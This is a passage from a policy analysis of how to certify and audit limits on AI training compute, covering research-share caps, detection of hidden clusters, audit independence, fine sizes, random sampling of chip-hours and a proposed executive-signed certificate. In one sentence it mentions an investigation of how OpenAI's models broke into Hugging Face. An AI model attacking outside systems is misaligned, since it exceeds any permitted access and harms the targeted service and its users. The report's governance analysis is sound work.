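The group prefers to limit research because researchers keep finding better training methods even while a large run is on hold. Lifland calls this a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements that could produce a sudden jump once training resumes. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed one training run by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the delay. Larsen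 and Dean roughly estimate that the 15% cap, starting in January 2027, would postpone an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe and would use it to negotiate a more durable agreement.

Both estimates come from the group promoting the cap, and they depend on how much research slows when it has less compute, which nobody has tested at this scale. But the point about research continuing during a delay is sound whatever the exact numbers are.

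The run cap is simpler to audit because it requires only a count of operations and a rule for what belongs to a run, while the share cap also requires a judgement about what each job was for. Auditors could use the same log for both caps, since it would record the chip-hours each run used. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of top speed.

### Where to publish it

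Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the disclosures in documents where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish, and move as soon as possible to financial filings or to a regulation with serious penalties. The first step is quick but weak, because SB 53's fines are small. Financial filings carry much more liability, including for the executives who certify them. However, only companies with public investors file them, and securities law protects investors, so a false compute figure that made no difference to investors might go unpunished.

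Larsen and Dean expect that a chief executive and board who could be liable for the figure would order internal checks even before anyone brought a case, much as executives who certify accounts do.

Larsen and Dean also note that a better channel would not stop executives from lying or employees from hiding things from executives. A company could also make its figures look better without anyone explicitly lying, which they say is possible with the loopholes that worry them most. They recommend that each report state that the company isn't using those loopholes. This is a clever remedy because some gaming that would otherwise be legal would become false certification, which an authority can punish.

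### What an error of 6% would hide

The authors judge that their basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to defeat it. They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even then. This figure is an informed guess, because nobody has yet run the system and the authors say they are not very confident in any particular detail. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent.

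How serious 6% is depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that declares 15% could be spending 21% on capabilities research, 40% more than the cap allows. If it means 6% of the declared share, the true figure would be at most 15.9%.

Either error could hide a large training run. For the company with a million H100-equivalents, the larger error, 6% of a year's compute, is 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the smaller, 0.9%, is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An audit accurate enough to show that a company has slowed its research could still miss a run above a 10²⁶ FLOP cap. Someone enforcing that cap would have to look at individual runs as well as the shares.

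### Caps in plans for international agreements

Several proposed treaties would instead cap single training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, four of which include numbers. Each row below describes one of those four.

| Cap on total training compute (FLOP) | Licensing or monitoring starts at (FLOP) | Cap on a cluster's speed (FLOP per second) |
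|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 10²² | None given |
| 10²⁵ | None given | None given |
| 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ |
| 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ |

The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the two stricter plans would have banned it and the other two would have required a licence. The strictest plan also separately caps further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP.

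Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs. An authority has to stop monitored chips from breaking the rules, make sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and find existing chips that are outside those sites. They think the first two are feasible. An authority can cut the power to a monitored site if all else fails, and it can follow new chips from the factory because very few companies can make them. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. They found that existing plans pay less attention to the third job, finding chips outside monitored sites.

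### Finding clusters that nobody declared

Large data centres are easy to spot. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers or large chillers are unusual on such a small building. One program that searches satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four below that. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

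Electricity records have a similar limit. A constant 10-megawatt load stands out to a utility, but it could also come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. A 100-kilowatt load doesn't stand out among those of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

The size of the cap determines how much this matters. The next table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach three of the proposed limits if its chips were as fast as H100s and ran at 40% of top speed. The last column gives Koopmanschap and Barten's view of how easily an authority could find the site if the owner made no effort to hide it.

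| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months | Feasible |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years | Mostly feasible |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years | Hard |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years | Infeasible from outside |

Breaking a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year would take a cluster of close to 100,000 chips, which satellites should be able to see. A cluster of 1,000 chips could break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and nobody can reliably find clusters that small. The stricter the cap, the more an authority would have to rely on chip records and informants.

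Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis using public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but owners who conceal a site would make the search harder. The paper does not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Sales records narrow the search for hidden clusters. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could then contain at most that many chips, and probably fewer, since many of them likely belong to small companies that have nothing to hide.

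### Checks inside the data centre

At a declared site, equipment could reduce how much an auditor has to trust the company's log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device calculates a hash of all the data that passes, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The auditor keeps the fingerprints and the developer keeps the data. Later, the auditor picks some fingerprints at random, and the developer has to send the matching data to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the auditor.

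The fingerprints stop the developer from rewriting its records after the draw. If it had misreported 0.1% of them, 3,200 reliable checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much data the site handles.

The device is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device needs guards or cameras to make sure no data leaves by another route, and it does not help find undeclared clusters.

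*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports a laboratory test in which a sensor on a chip's power supply could distinguish prohibited training from declared work. The method needs an honest recording of the declared work for comparison, so somebody has to supervise the recording. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way to prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with a slowdown.

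Most of this is not ready for use. Amodo, which builds such equipment, describes a pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) recommends concentrating on systems that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres.

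Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* discusses the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China, which aims to keep at least 98.5% of China's chips in sites that Americans can audit. The post estimates that the necessary technology is one to two years away. If China has about two million H100-equivalents, as Epoch's smuggling estimates imply for the end of 2025, the other 1.5% would be 30,000. These could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in ten days but would need more than two and a half years to reach 10²⁷.

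A treaty signed today would have to use cruder methods. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who disclaims expertise, concludes that a pause in training would probably mean shutting data centres down and sending inspectors. He thinks the new tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

Whether verification tools are adequate also depends on who might cheat. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of governing how people run finished AI models. Fifteen build on products that companies already sell, but none was rated adequate against a highly capable state. The tools may therefore be good enough for an American regulator to check an American company years before they are good enough to verify a treaty.

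### Checking training or only allowing approved models

Researchers disagree about which claim to verify first. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes two such claims. In inference-only verification, inspectors confirm that chips are used only to run permitted models, while in training verification they confirm that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP.

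Checking that a site runs only inference is arguably easier. An auditor can rerun a sample of the site's queries on a copy of the approved model and compare the answers, without having to judge what a research job was for. The site could also erase its computers' memory every few minutes, which would wipe out any half-trained model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists several such measures and argues that any one of them would probably make training infeasible with current methods. The author guesses that governments could put them in place in about a year, and that developers would need at least another year to find a way around them, unless AI sped up that research.

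Inference-only checks can support a ban on training but not a cap on it. Governments that want some training to continue, for safety research or better medical models, need someone to count the compute. Lui doesn't oppose work on inference-only checks but warns against putting most of the field's money and political effort into them. The AI Futures Project's plan would start with these checks and add verified training later, so part of the dispute is about timing.

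The two methods could also cover different chips. In Larsen and Dean's slowdown example, serving customers and checking for misuse account for 62% of compute, and the chips used for this only need to run finished models. If inference-only checks covered those chips, auditors could concentrate on the remaining 38% of compute.

### Who would do the auditing

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that begin to create a profession of AI auditors in California. SB 813 requires the state to certify, by 1 January 2028, independent organisations that verify AI systems (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and then bars anyone not on it from conducting audits that the law covers (Xinhua, 2026, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*). Those audits assess the controls, processes or systems that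 a company needs to comply with state law.

An audit of a compute disclosure might count if the disclosure were part of an SB 53 framework, but neither law requires one. The dates are also too late for Larsen and Dean's cap, which would begin in January 2027. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both because national and international standards are still developing and California's could conflict with them.

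The White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside auditors but doesn't define who qualifies or what makes them independent, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would profit from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions. A developer could keep its promise with a narrow audit by a firm that had helped design the controls.

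Funding for audits is already a problem. When METR investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided for free. Stan adds that METR used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR softened its findings, but Gujarat's experience with auditors paid by the plants they audited is a reason for caution. Lifland would ideally like the auditors to have government support, but doesn't specify who should choose or pay them.

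Auditors also need access, but access can make them less independent. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo thinks auditors need above all to talk to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. But he worries that evaluators who are given a desk and invited to staff drinks will come to see the employees as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

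Friendship between auditors and developers should bias a compute audit less than an audit of a model's safety. It can influence whether an evaluator calls a risk acceptable, but it is less likely to change a total of chip-hours that a second team can recalculate. It could much more easily influence how research is sorted by purpose.

Qualified auditors are also scarce. Chiodo says an audit team needs an expert for each role on the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. For compute, that would include people who know how companies schedule jobs on very large clusters, and most of these people work for the companies or their suppliers.

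### Secrecy

A developer could object that the log contains its most valuable secrets, including its training code and data. Competitors would learn something even from the published shares, for example that a company had suddenly moved compute into research.

The concern about competitors can be answered fairly well, because the public needs only a few percentages. Lifland considers publishing even those desirable but not strictly necessary, since an auditor could verify the figures in private. The auditor would still be a target for spies and a possible source of leaks. Fingerprints and secure facilities are meant to reduce that risk, but until they are ready, someone has to look at the records.

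Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. Amodei's plan would let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from evaluators' reports, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any right to remove information defeats the purpose. A compute report gives a company less reason to remove anything, because a percentage reveals no code, but the descriptions of sampled projects would probably cause disputes over what could be removed.

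### Cost

A company would lose more from the research it gave up than from the audit itself, and the United States might lose its lead over China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the country's real advantage is its AI compute, which is about nine times as much as China's and which it would keep during a slowdown. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

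On those figures, Parrack's argument supports a looser cap than 15%. Suppose the Chinese developer kept using 66% of its compute for capabilities research. An American developer with 3.5 times as much compute would need to use about 19% to match it. At 15%, the American developer would have a fifth less research compute than its rival. The United States would still have far more compute for everything else. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because its companies would have less advanced American models to copy or steal. But an American government that wanted to stay ahead in research would need either a higher cap or an agreement with China.

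### Definitions

The hardest objection is that nobody can define capabilities research exactly. A technique that makes a model easier to supervise may also make it more useful. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities even in counting compute create loopholes, and sorting compute by purpose adds many more ambiguities.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that no definition will be accurate and prefer one that covers too much work to one that covers too little. They would count doubtful work as capabilities research, though the definition can ignore jobs that use very little compute. If the definition is still too hard to apply, they suggest shortening the list of exceptions, so that narrow safety work or product development also counts as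 capabilities research.

This makes the rule harder to game, but it could discourage companies from reducing risks, which Casper and colleagues want accounting standards to avoid. A company with a 15% allowance would have to choose between safety work that counts towards it and research that earns more money.

An earlier proposal by the AI Futures Project avoids part of the problem. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies use at least, say, 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. Auditors would only have to check that the company had published the research, not decide what it was for. A company would have little reason to do its best capabilities research there, because its competitors could read it. However, safety research too sensitive to publish would have to share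 the remaining 5% with the company's other work, unless it fell under an exception.

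## What the cases imply for a certified compute limit

Since developers' compute reports have no track record yet, the older regimes are the best available guide to how a certified cap would work.

| Case | What the firm declares | Who measures | Who checks | Measured inaccuracy | Usual route of discovery | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old audits | Pollution within limits | Auditor hired by the plant | Almost nobody | About 34% of compliant readings false | Researchers' back-checks | Closure or power cut, mainly for the worst |
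| Gujarat, trial system | The same | Auditor assigned by lot | Second team, 20% of readings | About 8% false | Back-checks | The same, plus lower pay for inaccurate auditors |
| American power plants | Tons emitted | Plant's own monitor | EPA software, few visits | Unknown | A tip, in the one proven case | $5,200 per excess ton |
| Chinese power plants, strictest limit | Hourly emissions | Plant's own monitor | Government | Monitors fell 40%, satellite showed no fall | Satellite comparison | Historically less for lying than for polluting |
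| Corporate carbon reports | Yearly emissions | Company | Optional outside firm | 58% of figures later changed | Company's own revisions | Little or none |
| Diesel cars | Emissions within limits | Carmaker | EPA, repeating a known test | Up to 40 times the limit on the road | Outside road tests | Over $20 billion for Volkswagen |
| AI chip exports | Buyer, use and place | Nobody after delivery | Officials, rarely | Breaches in 6–20% of checks on risky exports | Investigations | Up to twice the deal's value, prison |
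| Company accounts | Accounts are fair | Company | Auditor, whom a public board inspects | About 10% of large companies a year | Employees, journalists, regulators | Up to 20 years in prison |
| Medicare bills | Treatment given | Doctor or hospital | Justice Department, often after a lawsuit | Unknown | Employees | Three times the false claim |
| American tax returns | Income | Taxpayer, often also an employer | IRS, partly at random | 1% of wages, 55% of income with little outside reporting | Audits, matching records | Back tax and penalties |
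| Norwegian importers | Compliance with chemical rules | Importer | Officials, by lot | About 34% of compliant declarations false | Random visits | A warning first |
| EU AI Act | Training compute | Developer | AI Office, on request | Unknown | None yet | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Proposed disclosures | Compute by purpose | Developer | Third-party auditor | About 6%, a guess | Untested | Depends on where the firm publishes |

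The percentages can't be ranked against each other, because some are shares of readings, some of companies and some of income. Comparisons within one regime are safer, such as between Gujarat before and after the reform, or between wages and rents on American tax returns.

### What the accurate regimes have in common

The most accurate figures in the table are American wages and the readings from Gujarat's trial. In both, the person who supplies the number gains little by understating it, and someone else has a second figure to compare it with. Landlords, Norwegian importers and Gujarat's old auditors faced no such comparison. Volkswagen faced a second test, but its cars could detect when they were being tested.

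The size of the penalty explains much less. Chief executives can face 20 years in prison for knowingly certifying false accounts, and about a tenth of large companies seem to have misreported in a typical year, although that estimate mostly covers years before the prison terms existed. Employees report their wages almost perfectly without a comparable threat. But these groups differ in many other ways, and none of the experiments varied the size of a fine, so the cases can't show that large fines are useless.

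Randomised experiments support only part of this. The favourable ones tested Gujarat's audit reform, Norway's visits compared with self-audits, and Denmark's audit threats. In two others, Norway's warning letters and Gujarat's extra inspections achieved little where small violations went almost unpunished. The evidence on larger bounties, inspections of auditors and Italy's random assignment comes from changes in law or access that researchers did not control, but those studies had reasonable comparison groups.

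Firms may report less truthfully when a limit is hard to meet. This lesson matters most for a cap, but it has weaker support. The evidence comes mainly from fewer than ten Chinese power plants. European car tests also fit the pattern, though much of the gap there came from legal gaming. It would be reasonable to plan for developers to behave worse under a cap than under today's thresholds, but this is not an established fact.

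### Where compute is easier to certify

A developer should at least know how much compute it has used. Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to keep careful accounts of its compute because compute is so expensive.

There are also few developers to watch. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that only a small number of companies have the computing power for advanced AI. According to Epoch AI data reported by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The US government could therefore inspect most of this hardware without a treaty.

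Suppliers could provide something like the employer's wage record. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report twice a year how many FLOP each customer used, with billing and usage records as evidence. The proposal is meant for possible limits on restricted customers, but an authority could also check a developer's declaration against the same reports. If a developer split a run between several cloud companies, the authority could add up the parts, provided it could connect the names the developer rented under.

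A large training run also needs many people, any of whom might report a breach. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a public letter asking for tools to slow development. This is only weak evidence that they would report their own employer, because signing a letter with so many colleagues is much safer.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The supplier's record is becoming less useful. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that Anthropic used to buy computing mostly as a service from companies such as Amazon and Google, but increasingly leases the equipment. It has signed $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. A company that leases out machines knows how many it delivered, but it may not know how many hours they ran or what they were used for. Even Anthropic's filing for its stock-market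 listing doesn't report how much of its contracted capacity has arrived or is in use.

Counting rules are another weakness. Developers can combine several trained models into one, and Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest of the original runs, since the combined model mostly reuses abilities that its parts already had. Ten models of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each could then be combined into one that counted as 9 × 10²⁵, although the total was 9 × 10²⁶. They recognise that this could hide compute but see no sign that developers do it to avoid a threshold. A cap would give developers a much stronger reason to do so. Some developers may also move to continuous training, which keeps updating a model and has no obvious end at which to sign a certificate. Both problems suggest that a cap should apply to all the compute that went into a model, including the compute used to train earlier models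 it was built from, rather than to a single run.

A developer that exceeds the cap also cannot undo the violation afterwards. An American power plant with high emissions can buy allowances and report honestly, but a developer would have to give up its model, so it has more to lose from telling the truth. If the model is dangerous, it may also do harm before any investigation ends.

### What a 3% fine is worth

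Suppose breaking a compute cap carried the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of yearly turnover, and a developer thought it had a 25% chance of detection, which is Epoch's guess for chip smuggling. The expected fine would be 0.25 × 3%, or 0.75% of turnover, which is less than three days' revenue.

The AI Act bases the maximum fine on turnover from the preceding financial year, so a fast-growing developer's fine can be small relative to its current revenue. For a fine in 2026, Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion would make the maximum $138 million and the expected fine about $35 million. Strauss and O'Reilly give Anthropic's revenue as $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, a year's revenue would be $68 billion, and a fine based on it would have a maximum of about $2 billion and an expected value of $510 million.

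Any estimate of what a model above the cap would earn is a guess. Suppose it raised revenue by 3% for a year and half of the increase were profit. Half is plausible because Anthropic contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead and its near-term costs are largely fixed. The developer would then gain 1.5% of turnover, or about $1 billion on the higher revenue figure, which is twice the expected fine. If the model raised revenue by 10%, the gain would be 5% of turnover, which is more than the maximum fine, so a purely self-interested developer would break the cap even if it was certain to be caught.

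Owners may care more about the share price than about a fine. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic recorded a $94.3 billion accounting loss because its rising valuation made the shares it owed to some investors more valuable. One per cent of that loss is $943 million, nearly twice the higher expected fine.

Making the developer withdraw the model has a limited deterrent effect. Even if withdrawal eliminated the whole gain, a developer with a 75% chance of escaping detection would still expect to keep three-quarters of it. In the first example, that is 1.1% of turnover, which exceeds 0.75%.

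The expected fine of $510 million would pay for less than five days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts at almost $10 billion for the third quarter. A $2 billion fine would still hurt. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company returned to an operating loss in the same quarter. Many developers would also obey for reasons other than money.

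### How far below the cap a declared figure must be

Honest estimates of the same run can differ by up to a factor of two, depending on the method. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a run that a developer declares at 6 × 10²⁵ might therefore have used 1.2 × 10²⁶. To ensure that a run stays within the cap despite an error of that size, the declared figure has to be at most half the cap, or 5 × 10²⁵. With the more typical factor of 1.4, it has to be at most 7.1 × 10²⁵.

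The authority's own measurement could also be too high. If it measures 1.9 × 10²⁶, the true figure could be 9.5 × 10²⁵, which is lawful. With any measurement between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶, the authority could neither clear the developer nor prove a breach. Many runs would fall in that fourfold range, because aiming just below the cap is legal and makes commercial sense.

Much of the uncertainty in the hardware method comes from utilisation, which Erben and colleagues put at between 20% and 60% for language models. The law could leave utilisation out and limit the number of chips multiplied by their hours and top speed, which is easier to count. At 40% utilisation, a limit of 2.5 × 10²⁶ on that product would allow 10²⁶ actual FLOP.

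This would be less fair, since a developer that reached 60% utilisation could perform 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and one that reached 20% only 5 × 10²⁵. It would also reward developers for running their chips more efficiently, which is a form of legal gaming. But an untrue certificate would usually contain a wrong number of machines or hours, which is much easier to prove than a wrong estimate of utilisation. Cloud companies could confirm those numbers from their bills. The law would also have to specify the top speed to use for each type of chip, preferably the speed in its fastest number format, so that developers couldn't choose a lower one.

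### How many chip-hours to check

Now suppose the developer hides a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP by logging it as something else, such as customer service. The run takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation. A company with a million H100s logs about 8.8 billion chip-hours a year, so the hidden run is 0.8% of the total.

The next table shows how many of this company's chip-hours the authority must check at random for a 95% chance of finding the hidden run. It uses the sampling formula from the random audits, where d is the probability that a check exposes a false entry.

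| Hidden run | Share of the year's chip-hours | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.08% | 3,744 | 7,488 | 18,722 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.8% | 373 | 748 | 1,871 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8% | 36 | 74 | 186 |

The authority has to sample chip-hours at random, rather than jobs. If the hidden run is one of a million jobs in the log, picking jobs at random would almost never find it.

The authority should also draw a sample every quarter. If the run fits into three months, it takes up 3.2% of that quarter's chip-hours, and 93 checks would find it with 95% probability. Four quarters of 93 checks come to about the same yearly total, but the authority would learn of the breach months earlier.

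Running more checks can be an easier way to raise the expected fine than legislating a higher one. With 373 checks and d = 0.5, the authority would find the run about 78% of the time. If it could then prove the breach, a 3% fine would have an expected value of 2.3% of turnover, which is more than the 1.5% gain in the earlier example but less than the 5% gain. Even if each check cost $100,000, all 373 would cost $37 million, about a third of what Anthropic spends on compute in a day.

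These numbers assume that the hidden run is in the log. A developer could instead claim that the chips were switched off. In Larsen and Dean's invented example, 7% of compute is idle, which at this company would be enough for more than eight runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The authority would need electricity readings for the chips reported as idle, as well as records of the busy ones.

Researchers call the general method "compute accounting". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that it trained no model above a threshold by showing that all its jobs were harmless and that together they used the data centres' full capacity. The developer can leave some chip-hours unexplained, as long as they are too few for a forbidden run. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, this company must explain at least 99.2% of the year's chip-hours.

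Some chips could be left out of the sample. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests putting chips into small groups whose connections to the outside are too slow for them to train a large model together. In the slowdown example, 62% of compute serves customers and monitors for misuse. If that compute ran on such chips, the authority could ignore it and would need about 140 checks instead of 373. It would still have to inspect the cables from time to time.

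### A compute certificate

These results suggest a certificate that covers the developer's chips and records as well as its largest total. The chief executive and the head of training could sign it every quarter, declaring that:

- the attached inventory lists every AI chip that the company and its subsidiaries owned, leased or rented;
- the log explains enough chip-hours that the rest could not have held a run above the cap;
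- no model exceeded the cap, counting the compute of any earlier models that went into it;
- the company did not use other companies' computers, or any other listed loophole, to get around the cap;
- the staff who add up the totals receive every log.

The last statement does the same job as the one about internal controls in company accounts.

A quarterly certificate comes too late to prevent a breach. The developer should also file a forecast before each large run, and pause the run at half the cap until an examiner has confirmed its count of the compute used so far. If the developer has undercounted by a factor of two, the run could already have reached the cap by then. If the authority adopted the simpler count of chips and hours, it could move this checkpoint closer to the cap.

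The records behind the certificate would include the job log, electricity readings, training code and saved copies of each model. It would be sensible to keep them for at least five years, since American export investigations commonly take four to five. The developer would hand over a fixed set of records, or digital fingerprints of them, before the authority drew its sample.

An outside auditor would compare the inventory with the chip makers' deliveries and the cloud companies' bills, then check the sampled chip-hours. The authority would choose the auditor by lot and pay it from a levy on all developers, and a second team would repeat a fifth of the checks. The Gujarat experiment supports this arrangement, but it involved textile plants and had dozens of possible auditors. If only three firms can audit a large cluster, choosing among them by lot provides much less independence, and government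 examiners might have to do some of the auditing.

The auditor must also be free to report what it found. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. A compute auditor should have the same right, and the developer should not be able to remove the totals or the list of unexplained discrepancies.

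Failed logs and broken chips will cause many discrepancies. Erben and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes that both sides agree beforehand on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure than the last, until the discrepancy is attributed to either technical error or malice. Under a compute limit, the developer might first explain the discrepancy, then produce the raw records, and finally let the examiner repeat part of the training run.

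Sanctions would depend on that finding. An honest mistake would lead to a correction and perhaps a small fee, and a developer that confessed to a breach before any check would pay much less than one that hid it. For a lie, a fine of 3% of turnover looks too low. If the developer gains 5% of turnover by lying and the chance of detection and proof is 50%, the fine has to exceed 10% of turnover to deter the lie. The authority could also refuse to approve the developer's next run until it had explained the last one, which is how the EPA finally got Volkswagen to confess. Managers who knowingly signed a false certificate, or told others to falsify the logs, would be personally liable. The authority would treat a missing log as seriously as a false one. Informants would receive a fixed reward.

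Developers might accept some of this. Anthropic already publishes figures on how it divides its compute and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. But no limit currently applies to those figures, so the company has little reason to distort them.

### What the certificate would catch

The certificate should work well against honest errors. Fixed counting rules would prevent many of them, and the comparison with bills and deliveries would find most large ones. The certificate should also make under-reporting a run risky, because the developer would have to falsify the job log, the electricity readings and the saved models consistently, before it knew which hours the examiner would choose. The risk would depend on d, which nobody has measured for AI training logs. The authority should measure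 it by planting false entries or running trials with a willing developer before relying on the numbers in the table.

An undeclared run in a listed data centre is harder to catch, but the records still have to account for the chip-hours, if only as idle time. The certificate does almost nothing about an undeclared run on chips missing from the inventory, because checking 373 or even 37,000 of the listed chip-hours would not find it. A site with 10,000 H100s, around the smallest that satellites can reliably pick out, could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten months. The authority would have to rely mainly on chip records and informants to find it. The signed inventory would still help, because executives who knew of the site would have committed a clear offence.

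A foreign government running the site itself could ignore the offence, and no authority could fine it. Its engineers might face prison for talking to inspectors. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think states could eventually check one another with six largely separate methods, from security features in chips to interviews and spying. The methods that rely on people could start soon, but their value depends on how many people know about a hidden violation and how loyal they are. States could probably evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Until then, certificates would mainly help governments regulate companies under their own laws.
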